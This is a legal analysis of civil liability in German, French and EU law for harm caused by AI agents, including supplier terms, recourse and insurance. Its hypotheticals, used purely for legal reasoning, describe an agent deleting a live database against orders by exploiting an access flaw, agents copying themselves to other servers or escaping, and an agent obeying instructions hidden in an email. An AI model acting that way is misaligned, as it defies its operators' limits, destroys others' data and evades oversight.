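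Whether the Act's high-risk duties qualify under section 823(2) is contested. One argument that they do is that article 1 lists protecting health, safety and fundamental rights among the Act's aims. Another is that several duties, such as the duty to suspend a system that endangers people, benefit identifiable individuals. German courts have become more open to such arguments since the Court of Justice's Mercedes-Benz judgment of 2023. After that judgment, the Federal Court of Justice used section 823(2) to award buyers of cars with unlawful emission controls between 5% and 15% of the purchase price, although it had earlier held that the approval rules did not protect buyers' financial interests.

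Opponents can point out that the Act leaves enforcement to public authorities and compensation to other laws. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have linked some breaches of the Act to damages claims. The legislature failed to agree on even that partial link, so it would be odd for courts to create a full one. A court would probably decide separately for each duty whether a breach supports a damages claim, because human oversight protects the people a system affects much more directly than a duty to keep technical documentation in order.

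A business that loses revenue has a much weaker case for protection under the Act than a wrongly rejected job applicant. The business could argue that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business, so the Act must protect its turnover as well. But that reading would turn almost any financial loss into a fundamental rights matter.

A claimant has less to prove in France, where breaking a legal duty normally counts as fault in itself and courts do not usually ask whether the rule was meant to protect her. She still has to prove that the breach caused her loss. A company that failed to train its supervisors could reply that even a well-trained supervisor could not have stopped the agent in time.

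A court can also use the Act merely as evidence of what a careful company does. A company that complies with the Act can still be negligent, because a court may decide that the situation called for more than the legal minimum.

The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 weakens these arguments for now. An applicant whom an agent rejects this month cannot rely on those duties as a protective statute or, in France, treat their breach as automatic fault. She can still cite the published text as a description of sensible precautions. The company will answer that the legislature gave businesses more time. That answer is fair for detailed testing or record-keeping, but it is a poor excuse for letting an agent send rejections that nobody reads, because ordinary care required a check before the AI Act existed.

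In the deletion case the delay makes no difference, because an ordinary coding agent is not high-risk.

### The claim for €200,000

The customer should first claim lost profit, not lost revenue, because that is what courts in both countries compensate. If the customer is an online shop that lost €200,000 in revenue but saved €80,000 on goods and delivery, it lost €120,000. It must also subtract orders that shoppers placed a few days later instead.

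**Under German law**, the customer's best claim is in contract against the company that used the agent. Section 280 of the Civil Code covers pure economic loss. The customer has to prove that the company breached a duty, such as keeping the data safe, and that the breach caused the loss. The law then presumes that the company was at fault unless it proves otherwise. That will be hard if the agent had permission to delete the live database and there was no usable backup.

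The main obstacle to a claim is likely to be the contract, because companies often cap their liability. A negotiated cap is generally valid for ordinary negligence. German courts are stricter about standard terms, even between businesses. They usually treat a clause as void if it excludes liability for gross negligence or makes the contract's central duties meaningless. For ordinary negligence, standard terms can normally limit liability for breaching those duties to typical, foreseeable loss, which includes a few days of lost sales if the customer runs a shop on the software.

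The customer's German claim against the builder will probably fail. The customer lost money and did not own the disks, so it has no claim under section 823(1). The criminal offence of deleting someone's data can serve as a protective statute, but the offence requires intent. German courts sometimes let an outsider benefit from the duties in someone else's contract, here the contract between the builder and the company. They generally refuse if the outsider has an equivalent contractual claim of its own, and this customer has one against the company.

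The result changes if the agent wiped a disk that the customer owned. In the Karlsruhe court's view, wiping the disk is damage to property, and the lost profit results from that damage. The customer could then also rely on a 1968 judgment about a contaminated vaccine that killed a farmer's chickens. Under that judgment, once a claimant proves that a manufacturer's defective product damaged her property, the manufacturer has to show that it was not careless.

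**Under French law**, the customer can sue both companies, but on different grounds. It must sue the company that used the agent in contract, because French law does not let one party to a contract sue the other in tort for breaching it. If the company promised a result, such as restoring data within a day, the customer need only prove that the company failed to deliver it. If the company promised only its best efforts, the customer must prove carelessness. Damages are limited to losses that were foreseeable when the parties signed, unless the breach was deliberate or grossly negligent. A contractual cap on damages is generally valid unless the breach was deliberate or grossly negligent, or the cap deprives the company's essential obligation of its substance.

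The customer can sue the builder under articles 1240 and 1241 of the French Civil Code, even though its loss is purely economic. It must prove that the builder was at fault. The fault can be carelessness, such as letting the agent delete a live database without confirmation, or a breach of the builder's contract with the company. If the customer relies on the breach, the builder can hold it to the limits on liability in that contract, under a 2024 judgment of the Cour de cassation. The customer is therefore better off proving carelessness that does not depend on the contract.

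In both Germany and France, a court can reduce the award if the customer's own carelessness contributed to the loss. German law also requires the customer to limit the damage, for instance by taking orders by telephone while its online shop is down. French courts have traditionally refused to impose this duty on tort victims.

The claim will often depend on records that other companies hold:

| What the customer must show | Useful records | Who usually has them |
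|---|---|---|
| The limits the agent was under | The engineer's instructions and the builder's built-in ones | Company and builder |
| Its access | Account permissions, and who granted them | Company |
| What it did | Commands and results, with times | Company or builder |
| Whether a human approved | Approval requests, answers and settings | Company or builder |
| Earlier warnings | Test results, incident reports and support messages | Both |
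| The lost profit | Sales and costs in comparable weeks | Customer |

The agent's own explanation of why it deleted the database is much weaker evidence. The model generates it afterwards, and it may be wrong.

Neither the AI Act's logging duties nor the disclosure rules for defective products help this customer, so it should write to both companies immediately and ask them to preserve their records. In France, a customer with a legitimate reason can ask a judge to order this before suing, under article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure. German courts can order a party to produce specific documents but do not allow a general search through its files. However, they expect a defendant to explain facts that only it can know, and may accept the customer's version if the defendant says nothing. If a company deletes relevant logs after receiving such a letter, the court may draw conclusions against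 it.

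## Liability without fault for what the agent does

Suppose the company in the deletion case had been careful. It gave its coding agent access only to a test copy of the database, and it kept a separate backup. The agent found a previously unknown flaw in the access controls and used it to delete the live database. Restoring the data took a day, and the business customer lost its €200,000 in revenue. A negligence claim fails because nobody was careless. To recover its loss, the customer needs a rule that makes the company liable for the agent's act even when the company is not at fault.

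European countries have rules that make someone liable without fault for their employees, for those who help them perform a contract, and for things in their keeping. Legislators wrote these rules for people and physical objects, so courts must decide whether they cover software. EU data protection law also gives a right to compensation. This right depends on fault, but the defendant has to disprove it.

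### Employees

Vicarious liability means being liable for harm that someone else caused, as an employer is for an employee. In Germany, section 831 of the Civil Code applies to anyone who "uses another person to perform a task", in LawEuro's English text. But the employer avoids liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee with proper care, or that the damage would have happened anyway. In a German judgment translated by the University of Texas School of Law, a city was not liable under section 831 for the way its medical staff applied an ointment, because it had chosen its doctors and nurses carefully and trained nurses needed no supervision for such a simple task.

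The employee must also have caused the damage while carrying out the task. Disobeying orders does not by itself put an act outside the task. A courier who speeds against orders is still delivering parcels, but one who steals a bicycle on the way is usually acting for himself.

Even if a German court extended section 831 to AI agents, the careful company above would avoid liability. The claimant would benefit only because the company would have to prove that it had taken care, which helps someone who cannot see the company's records. The business customer would not benefit at all, because section 831 does not cover pure economic loss either. The outside firm in the break-in case has a stronger claim if the agent altered data on servers that the firm owns.

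Other countries have different rules. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report for the European Commission by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, gives Austria and Poland as examples. An Austrian employer is liable in tort only for a helper who is unfit for the work or known to the employer to be dangerous. A Polish employer is strictly liable for a subordinate's culpable conduct.

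Article 1242 of the French Civil Code also makes employers strictly liable for damage that employees cause in their functions, so careful selection is no defence. In 1988, the Cour de cassation held that an employer escapes liability only if the employee acted outside his functions, without authorisation and for purposes unrelated to his duties. In that case, an insurance company's salesman had kept a customer's money for himself, but the insurer was still liable because selling investments to customers was his job.

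An agent that breaks a limit acts without authorisation, but that meets only one of the conditions. Another is acting for unrelated purposes, which is harder to identify in software because it has no private life and no personal use for money. An agent might meet this condition if it copies itself to another server when no task called for it, or if it serves an attacker by following instructions hidden in an email.

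The most workable test is whether the act was a way, however bad, of carrying out the assigned task. The agents in the deletion and applicants cases were fixing code and tidying an inbox, so the company would remain liable for their acts. It might not be liable for the agent that copied itself, which would leave victims least protected against the most alarming behaviour. A court might therefore prefer not to apply the exception to software.

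A French court would first have to treat the agent as an employee. The rule concerns a person who takes orders from another, and it normally requires that this person was at fault. Software is not a person, and it is doubtful that it can be at fault.

Both countries' rules cover the people who work with the agent. If an engineer carelessly gave the agent too much access, the engineer is the employee, so the claimant doesn't have to argue that the agent is like one. A French company cannot then avoid liability by showing that it had trained the engineer well.

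### Helpers in performing a contract

Section 278 of the German Civil Code is much stricter than section 831, but it applies only between parties who already have a legal relationship, such as a contract. A party that owes a performance is liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform, as if the fault were its own. If a removal firm's worker carelessly drops a customer's piano, the firm is liable even if he was its best worker. It is also liable if he ignored instructions, as long as his act was closely connected with the job. The firm can limit its liability in the contract, and an individually negotiated clause may even exclude liability for a helper's intentional acts.

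Most German scholars have treated machines as tools, which section 278 does not cover. In *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, Hacker (2018) illustrates this with a cleaner whose vacuum explodes without warning and destroys a vase. If the cleaning company chose and maintained the machine properly, the owner of the vase has to claim from the manufacturer.

Hacker would apply section 278 by analogy to a sufficiently autonomous agent, meaning one that humans correct rarely or never, but not to one they have to guide constantly. In his example, a cleaning robot mistakes a table with a tree-shaped stand for a real tree further away, bumps into it and breaks a €500 vase. The damage comes from an independent decision that nobody could specifically predict, which is the kind of risk a company takes with staff. If a fully autonomous robot explodes because of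 bad soldering, the damage would still fall under product liability.

Under this test, a coding agent that works alone for hours is a helper. If an engineer must approve every command, the agent is a tool, and the company is liable for the engineer's carelessness, not for what the agent does.

Lohmann and Preßler (2021), in *Die Rechtsfigur des Erfüllungsgehilfen im digitalen Zeitalter*, agree that section 278 can apply only by analogy, because it refers to "persons", and in the German Civil Code a person must have legal capacity, the ability to hold rights and duties. But they argue that without the analogy, a company that delegates work to AI would owe its customer only good organisation. The German legislature accepted that result for torts in section 831 but deliberately rejected it for contracts. They also think the decision to delegate matters more than how clever the helper is, since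 human helpers range from unskilled labourers to specialists.

The most common objection is that software cannot be at fault. An agent selects whatever its training makes the best option, so it cannot be careless in the way a distracted worker can. Hacker considers three replies:

- Courts could accept the objection and refuse the analogy.
- They could drop the fault requirement, though he thinks only the legislature may do that.
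- They could use a substitute for fault, such as whether the same act would have been careless if the company had done it itself.

He prefers a substitute, but Lohmann and Preßler argue that courts don't need one. The contractual duty belongs to the company, so strictly speaking even a human helper cannot be at fault for breaching it. A court only has to compare what the helper did with the care that the company promised. Suppose a care robot leaves a resident alone for a moment and she falls. The court would ask whether the home owed her supervision at that moment, regardless of the robot's state of mind.

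Other critics say that the analogy would indirectly give software legal capacity, which is a decision for the legislature. This objection is unconvincing for section 278, because the customer sues the company, not the helper. It has more force in the law on representatives. *AI as Agents* (2022) argues that agency law needs a declaration of intent, which an AI system without legal personality cannot make. Section 278 requires no such declaration, because a helper only has to do the work. Still, the objection has been influential in Switzerland, whose earlier law was the model for section 278. The Swiss provision no longer mentions the helper's fault, yet most Swiss authors who have considered the question refuse to extend it to AI.

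If a German court accepted the analogy, the careful company would owe the business customer its lost profit, subject to any valid cap in the contract, because an engineer who used a security flaw to delete a live database after being told to leave it alone would plainly have been careless. The customer could also argue that the agent's builder was the helper, since a company is a legal person. German courts do not usually treat the supplier of a tool as a helper, so this argument is strongest if the builder runs the agent as a service and itself does part of the work that the company owes. The customer would also have to show that the builder was at fault.

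### Things in a company's keeping

Another rule in article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes people liable for damage caused by things in their keeping, so applying it to an AI agent would not require comparing the agent with a human. Since a 1930 judgment, a keeper has been liable even if he was careful, unless he proves that the damage was caused by an outside event he could neither foresee nor resist. It makes no difference whether he authorised what the thing did, because the rule covers accidents such as a tile falling from a roof.

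Whether software is a "thing" in this sense is unsettled. The article does not expressly require things to be tangible, but French courts have mostly applied it to physical objects. In 2017 the French justice ministry proposed limiting the rule to tangible things, but Parliament has not adopted the proposal. A defendant can cite the proposal as evidence of how lawyers understand the rule, and a claimant can reply that the limit would not need to be added if it already existed. The claimant could also argue that the relevant thing is the server on which the agent ran, but this seems artificial because the agent's commands caused the damage and the server worked as it should.

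The claimant must then identify the keeper, meaning whoever had the use, direction and control of the thing. French courts have applied this test since a 1941 judgment about a stolen car, whose owner had lost all three to the thief. A company that runs a coding agent clearly uses and directs it, but its control is weaker because the model provider trained the model and the builder can change the harness overnight.

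French courts have sometimes divided the keeping of a thing between its user and the manufacturer that determines its internal structure, most famously in a series of judgments about exploding oxygen cylinders. If a court did the same for an agent, the company using it would blame the deletion on the model's structure, and the builder would blame it on how the company used the agent. The division suits a cylinder with a hidden flaw much better than an agent, whose behaviour always depends on both the model and the instructions. A court that wants to give victims a clear defendant would do better to treat the company that set the agent to work as the keeper.

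In the break-in case, the developer might argue that it stopped being the keeper when the agent escaped. The car case differs because a thief took control of the car, while nobody took control of this agent. The French Civil Code's rule on animals is a closer comparison because it expressly keeps the owner liable for an animal that has strayed or escaped.

The Czech Civil Code's definition of a thing includes intangibles, so software fits within its rule on damage that a thing causes by itself. However, the Expert Group notes that the person responsible for the thing can escape liability by proving proper supervision. A developer that tested its agent carefully would therefore have a defence under Czech law that it would not have under French law, if French courts accept that software is a thing.

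These rules mainly help outsiders, since French law confines the business customer in the deletion case to its contract claim against the company.

### Whether an agent is like an employee

Wherever a rule speaks of persons, a claimant has to argue from the similarity between an agent and an employee:

1. A company answers for its employees because it chooses them, directs their work and profits from it.
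2. A company that gives the same work to an AI agent also chooses the agent, directs it and profits from it.
3. The company should therefore bear the same risk for the agent as for an employee.

The Expert Group found this reasoning "quite convincing" and proposed that a company using autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable to the same extent as it would be for the human. In the report's example, a hospital should be liable if its surgical robot harms a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction, even if the hospital took every possible precaution. The proposal leaves each country's rules on helpers unchanged, so a German company that could avoid liability for a carefully chosen employee could also avoid it for a carefully chosen agent.

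The group had more trouble deciding what counts as misconduct by a machine. It reached no final conclusion, but leaned towards judging machines by the human standard until they become better than humans at avoiding harm, and then comparing them with other technology on the market. If a robot makes a cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made, the misconduct is obvious. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robot's, the question is whether the hospital should have bought a better robot. Deleting a database in breach of a clear order is an easy case, since it would be misconduct in a human engineer too.

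As Hacker points out, customers also profit when a company uses AI, for example through lower prices, which weakens the premise about profit. He thinks the better reason for liability is that the company can control the risk more cheaply than its customer can. The company selects the agent and can test it regularly, while the customer may not know that an agent is doing the work.

The premise about direction faces a more serious objection. Employers influence employees through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal, but Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. However, an employer is liable even for an employee's act that it could not have prevented, so imperfect control alone has never ruled out liability. A company can also limit an agent's access more tightly than an employee's, at least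 before the agent starts work.

Control is also divided. In a separate proposal for strict liability, the Expert Group distinguished a "frontend operator", who decides when to use the technology, from a "backend operator", who continuously defines its features and supports it. Whichever operator has more control would be liable. For a hosted coding agent, that could well be the builder. Control over a temporary worker is similarly divided, because an agency selects her and another company directs her daily work, but she still has an employer under the law. Shared control therefore bears more on how the companies should divide the compensation than on whether the victim should receive it.

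Later scholars disagree on whether employees are the right comparison. Beckers and Teubner's *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* rejects the view that AI systems are tools and proposes liability for algorithmic helpers. Herbosch thinks AI agents largely resemble traditional products. *Employer's Vicarious Liability for Damage Caused by an AI Worker* (2025) examines whether vicarious liability is the best model for systems that do work only humans could do before. In the EU, comparing agents with products would not help the business customer, which has no product liability claim.

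The EU has not enacted the group's proposal on helpers, so a claimant must persuade a national court to adopt the analogy. Her chances are best under section 278, because the company chose to make a promise and to use an agent to keep it. They are worse in tort, because the court would be creating a new liability towards strangers, which judges may well leave to the legislature.

### Compensation under data protection law

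A claim for compensation under article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is usually brought against the "controller", the person or company that decides why and how to process personal data. A controller is exempt only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

In *GP v juris GmbH* (C-741/21), decided by the Court of Justice in 2024, a German lawyer had told juris, which runs a legal database, to stop using his data for marketing. He received two more leaflets, complained, and then received another. In its defence, juris said that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee might not have followed its instructions.

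The Court held that a controller cannot escape liability merely by showing that it gave instructions and someone ignored them, because it must make sure that its employees apply its instructions correctly. The controller has to prove that no breach of its own data protection duties caused the damage. The Court described this as liability for fault, with the burden of proof on the controller.

The result should also apply to AI agents, although the ruling does not automatically cover them. The Court relied partly on a provision about "any natural person" who acts under the controller's authority, and an agent is not a natural person. But the exemption in article 82 does not depend on who or what disobeyed, and the Court warned that a wider exemption would undermine the right to compensation. A company that processes data through its own software is also doing the processing itself, so it has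 even less reason to blame somebody else. Having instructed the agent not to do something should therefore not be a complete defence.

Under the ruling, a company is not liable for damage its agent does with personal data if it can show that it met all its duties and the damage happened anyway. Taylor Wessing's note *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024) adds that a controller may still have a defence if someone acted outside his duties and on his own account, which the Court did not have to consider. This defence resembles the French exception for employees and is just as hard to apply to software.

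In the deletion case, the consumer may also be able to claim her €3,000 under article 82 of the GDPR. Photos of identifiable people are personal data, and the GDPR treats their accidental destruction as a data breach. If poor security allowed the deletion, the company that stored the photos may have to pay. A company as careful as the one in the example above would have a good defence. Article 82 is unlikely to help the business customer, because its lost sales are not a loss of its own personal data.

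The rejected applicants may benefit most. Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing, and the recitals give recruitment without human intervention as an example. A company that did not know its agent was rejecting people will find it hard to rely on the exceptions, such as explicit consent.

An applicant must still prove damage, because the Court of Justice confirmed that a breach alone is not enough. The damage can be slight and need not be financial. To be compensated for the lost job, she must show that she lost a real chance of getting it because of the rejection. The award covers only her actual loss, and neither the seriousness of the company's breach nor the number of times the agent rejected her increases it.

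## How the loss is divided among the companies and their insurers

In the deletion case, the consumer who lost her family photos may have claims against the company that stored them, the agent builder and the model provider, but she can collect her €3,000 only once. Whoever pays her will try to pass the cost on, as will whoever compensates the business customer for its €200,000. How much they recover depends largely on contracts that neither victim has seen.

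### Joint liability and recourse

Companies that are jointly and severally liable each owe the victim the full amount. She can choose the one that is easiest to sue, and if another is insolvent, the remaining companies bear its share. Article 12 of the European Union's 2024 product liability directive applies this rule to all companies liable under it for the same damage. Under Article 14, a company that has paid the victim can claim against the others (a right called recourse), but national law determines the shares.

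German law starts from equal shares and adjusts them for how far each company caused the damage and how careless it was. French courts look mainly at how serious each company's fault was. Suppose the model produced a forbidden command and the builder's harness ran it without checking it. If the builder has paid the consumer €3,000 and a German court assigns it two-thirds of the responsibility, it can recover €1,000 from the model provider.

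The builder can later use the deployer's carelessness in a claim against the deployer, although that carelessness does not reduce the consumer's claim against the builder. The builder's claim will often rest on general national law, because Article 14 covers only companies that are liable under the directive.

Under Article 12, a builder cannot recover its loss from the maker of a defective software component if the builder waived that right in their contract and the maker was a small company when the component went on the market. "Small" means fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, counting partner and linked companies, so a five-person subsidiary of a large group does not qualify. The waiver does not bind the victim, who can still sue the small company for full damages.

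The big model providers are far too large for this rule, but they can probably obtain such a waiver too, if it survives review under national law on standard contract terms. Article 12 expressly leaves national law on recourse in place, and companies can generally agree on how to split a loss. One could infer the opposite from the rule itself, since the directive would hardly need to mention small companies if a provider of any size could obtain a waiver.

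The directive does not cover the business customer's €200,000 loss. Under German law the builder probably owes that customer nothing, so the deployer cannot treat the builder as a joint debtor. The deployer has to claim under its contract with the builder, where having to compensate a customer counts as a loss.

### What the suppliers' terms provide

The written agreements that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems cover information and access but not who pays for a loss. That depends on the commercial terms, and most customers accept the supplier's terms.

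Under the section on agentic features in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, the user decides what access, authority and instructions to give agents and is "responsible for actions they take and content they share" on the user's behalf. The user must also set appropriate limits, review the agents' actions and check accounts for mistaken purchases.

A company that told its agent to leave live systems alone could argue that the words "on your behalf" do not cover the deletion. OpenAI would answer that the same section makes the customer responsible for limits and oversight, which would be pointless if the customer were responsible only when the agent followed instructions. OpenAI's reading is probably better, but a German court would resolve real ambiguity in a standard term against the company that drafted it.

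Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for "all activity under its account". The customer must also judge where human review is appropriate before it uses or shares an output. This duty suits a chatbot, because someone can read the answer before acting on it. An agent's output may be a command that other software runs immediately, so the customer has to decide on human review before the agent starts.

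The terms for coding agents are more specific. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for Cursor, users who let the product run code without confirmation assume all the risks, including data loss. Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, requires customers to back up their data routinely and accepts no liability for its loss or destruction (*Enterprise Terms of Service*, 2026). Replit's *Shared responsibility model* makes users responsible for approving sensitive actions and calls for "a real review, not a click-through". None of these suppliers requires a human to approve every action.

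An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's liability to outsiders. The table compares the terms of two model providers and one agent product. The OpenAI row comes from the May 2025 version of the company's agreement with business customers.

| Supplier | Limit on its liability | Losses it excludes | Its indemnity for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fees for the previous 12 months | Indirect and consequential loss, including lost profits, revenue and data | Intellectual property claims |
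| OpenAI | Fees for the previous 12 months | Indirect and consequential loss, including lost profits | Intellectual property claims |
| Anysphere | Fees for the previous six months or $100, whichever is more | Indirect and consequential loss, including lost profits | None in its general terms |

OpenAI lifts both limits for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, although they apply the limits only as far as the law permits. Large customers often negotiate separate agreements.

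These limits are low compared with the damage an agent can do. A company that pays $200 a month for Cursor could recover at most $1,200. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set an even lower limit for beta services, of $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less. A company trying a new agent feature should therefore check whether the supplier has labelled it a beta.

The law firm Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) argues that suppliers exclude liability for the losses that agents are most likely to cause, such as those from a coding agent deleting a database. It also points out that the supplier largely controls how the agent behaves within the customer's permissions. This criticism is fair when a clause excludes liability for every failure, but weaker when the customer gave the agent needless access, because the supplier cannot see how much loss a deletion would cause and the customer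 can prevent it. Clifford Chance expects suppliers to offer better terms over time, as they did with earlier cloud software, but advises customers with little bargaining power to restrict what the agent can do.

The builder may also have to indemnify the model provider. Under the 2025 agreement, a business customer must cover OpenAI's liability for outsiders' claims related to the customer's own applications, and the cap does not apply to this indemnity. If the consumer sued OpenAI because its model was a defective component of the coding agent, OpenAI would have to pay her but could then ask the builder for the full €3,000 plus legal fees, even if the model was the main cause of the loss. With thousands of victims, an uncapped indemnity could ruin a small builder. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower. Its customers must cover only claims about their inputs and data or about forbidden uses,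 except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law.

### Whom the clauses bind, and when they fail

A contract generally binds only the parties to it. The rejected applicants and the firm whose systems an agent entered never accepted these terms, so no cap limits their claims. French law makes an exception and applies the cap to an outsider who bases her claim on the breach of somebody else's contract. Article 15 of the product liability directive protects victims from such limits even if they signed the contract.

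Consumers have further protection. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a consumer is not bound by a standard term that, contrary to good faith, creates a significant imbalance to her detriment. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in the version for users who contract with its American company, make the user responsible for all the agent's actions and exclude liability even for direct damages as far as the law permits. A court in the EU would be unlikely to enforce that exclusion against a consumer. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, by contrast, require the company to use reasonable skill and care towards consumers, make it responsible for loss caused by a breach, and leave statutory rights intact. An addendum for business users caps liability and excludes it for lost profits and data.

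In the purchase case, the shopping agent's supplier may tell the consumer that she is responsible for the agent's transactions, but the EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services requires a digital service to do what the contract promises and what consumers can reasonably expect. An agent that ignores a €500 limit arguably falls short of that standard. The directive lets her demand a repair or a price reduction, and national law governs damages. If the agent had booked a non-refundable hotel room, a claim against its supplier might be her best way to recover the amount spent over the limit.

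Businesses have less protection, and it varies by country. When a standard term between companies goes further than the law allows, German courts strike out the whole term instead of narrowing it. A builder whose standard liability cap makes no exception for gross negligence may therefore have no cap at all, even for an ordinary mistake. Adding "to the extent permitted by law" usually does not save the clause. A cap the parties actually negotiated is much safer, but German courts require proof that the supplier was seriously willing to change it.

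Companies can avoid this control by choosing another country's law, which they are generally free to do in a cross-border contract. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, apply Irish law to customers in the European Economic Area and send disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin. Irish law restricts liability clauses between businesses much less than German law does. A German builder's own liability cap could therefore be void against its customers while its model provider's cap still binds it.

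### The deletion loss in figures

Suppose the deployer has paid €200,000 to the business customer and €3,000 to the consumer, for a total of €203,000. The business customer saved no costs during the outage, so all of its lost revenue was lost profit. German law governs the deployer's contract with the builder, which has a negotiated liability cap of €50,000 with an exception for gross negligence and intent. The builder's contract with the model provider excludes liability for consequential loss.

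If the builder was merely careless, for instance because its product did not ask for confirmation before deleting a database, the deployer recovers €50,000 and bears the remaining €153,000. The deployer's own carelessness may not change this. If a court holds the deployer 20% responsible because it gave the agent too much access, its claim falls from €203,000 to €162,400, which is still far above the €50,000 cap.

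To recover the €50,000 it paid, the builder has to show that the model provider broke their contract, which is hard if the provider supplied the model "as is". It also has to show that the contract's exclusion of consequential loss doesn't cover the payment. The provider will argue that it does, because the payment compensates for another company's lost sales. The builder can reply that paying customers for deleted data is a direct and ordinary result of a faulty coding model. Courts in different countries distinguish direct from consequential loss differently, and a clause that lists lost profits and data, as Anthropic's does, favours the provider. Even if the builder wins, a cap may limit what it recovers. If the cap equals the past year's fees and those were €30,000, the builder would recover €30,000 and bear the other €20,000.

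Now suppose the builder kept selling the product without a warning after three customers reported that an update had disabled the setting that protects live databases. A court could well find gross negligence, which removes the cap. The builder would then owe the deployer the full €203,000, or €162,400 if the deployer was 20% responsible. The exclusion in the builder's contract with the model provider would still apply, because it was the builder that ignored the reports.

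| Situation | Deployer bears | Builder bears | Model provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder careless, both clauses hold | €153,000 | €50,000 | €0 |
| Same, but the exclusion fails and the provider's cap is €30,000 | €153,000 | €20,000 | €30,000 |
| Builder ignored a known fault | €0 | €203,000 | €0 |
| Same, with the deployer 20% responsible | €40,600 | €162,400 | €0 |
| Same, but the provider also ignored the fault, loses its protection and bears half of the builder's share | €40,600 | €81,200 | €81,200 |

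The wording of the cap matters in the last three rows. German law allows a negotiated cap to cover gross negligence, but never intent. If the contract made no exception for gross negligence, the deployer could recover more than the cap only by proving that the builder accepted that its agent might delete somebody's data. In France, the cap would not apply to gross negligence, whatever the contract said.

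The deployer could also try to recover the consumer's €3,000 under the product liability directive, which lets a person who has taken over the victim's rights bring her claim. If the deployer acquired those rights when it paid her, it could claim the €3,000 from the model provider, and no cap would apply because the two have no contract. It could try the same claim against the builder, but the builder would object that the deployer had agreed to the cap for all its claims. A lawsuit would hardly be worthwhile for a single consumer's claim, but it would be for the claims of 10,000 consumers.

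### What insurers cover

Many older business policies do not mention AI, so whether they cover an agent's mistake depends on their general wording. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available. The American insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability cover. It excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, so it would apply whether or not an agent had kept to its limits.

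Under other policies, cover can depend on whether the agent acted within its authority. In 2017, the German insurers' association GDV published model terms for cyber insurance, which insurers are free to change. The terms cover losses from certain events, such as attacks, malware, interference with the company's systems and unauthorised access to its data. When a company's own coding agent deletes a database, the insurer can argue that the access was authorised because the agent used valid credentials. The company can reply that it had forbidden the agent to touch live systems. If that reply succeeds, the company is better covered when its agent disobeys an instruction than when it follows an unwise one.

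The model terms also require at least weekly backups, stored separately. A company that kept its only backup on the same volume as the live database, as in the PocketOS incident, could therefore lose some or all of its cover.

Newer policies cover AI failures directly. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover that pays when an AI system misses an agreed level of performance. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when a system performs worse than it did at the outset, for example when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy suits a gradual decline better than a single catastrophic error, because an agent that follows 99.99% of its instructions may still be performing as expected when it deletes a database.

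The American company AIUC, founded to insure AI agents, links its cover to audits under its own standard, AIUC-1, which includes safeguards against tool calls beyond an agent's intended scope. Under this approach, an insurer can cover the risk that an agent exceeds its authority, and its main concern is whether the company had the promised controls in place. A company that later switches off an approval step could endanger its cover. German law, for example, lets an insurer reduce or refuse payment if, after signing, the policyholder significantly increases the risk without the insurer's consent.

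The caps in the suppliers' contracts also limit what the deployer's insurer can recover. Suppose the deployer's policy covers the €203,000 except for the first €10,000. The insurer pays €193,000 and takes over the deployer's claim against the careless builder, but the contract caps that claim at €50,000. German law lets the policyholder recover its uncovered loss first, so €10,000 goes to the deployer and €40,000 to the insurer. The deployer ends up with no loss, and its insurer bears the remaining €153,000.

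The builder's insurance matters most when its liability cap does not apply, because a small company may be unable to pay €203,000 by itself. By statute, a German liability insurer can refuse to pay for damage that the policyholder caused intentionally, but not for damage caused by gross negligence alone. Professional liability policies often also exclude knowing breaches of duty. A builder that ignored three reports of the same fault might therefore lose both its cap and its insurance, leaving the deployer with a claim for the full amount against a company that cannot pay it.

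## The argument that victims are left without a remedy, and the proposals to help them

A deployer that sues an insolvent builder at least has a claim. Some politicians fear that other victims of AI agents will not get that far, because no existing law clearly gives them one. Their argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation.
2. Product liability does not protect companies or cover pure economic loss.
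3. Negligence is hard to prove when an agent acted by itself and other companies hold the records.
4. The rules on liability without fault concern people and physical things, and may not reach software.
5. Therefore, some people whom an agent harms have no effective remedy.

Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argues mainly that a fine under the Act can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that fault and causation are especially hard to prove when an AI system decides autonomously (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

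The premises are mostly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the list of laws leaves out contract, payment and data protection law. The consumer whose agent bought a €780 phone can withdraw from the purchase, and the business customer that lost €200,000 can bring a breach-of-contract claim against the company that used the agent. The argument therefore applies only to victims who have none of these claims or can't realistically use the ones they have.

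### Which victims fall into the gap

Defenders of the existing law can reply that somebody chose the agent, gave it access and set it to work, so a court can nearly always find a person or company to hold liable. Where the rules fit badly, courts have adapted them without waiting for a new statute. French judges made the keepers of things strictly liable in 1930, and German judges required a vaccine manufacturer to disprove its carelessness in 1968.

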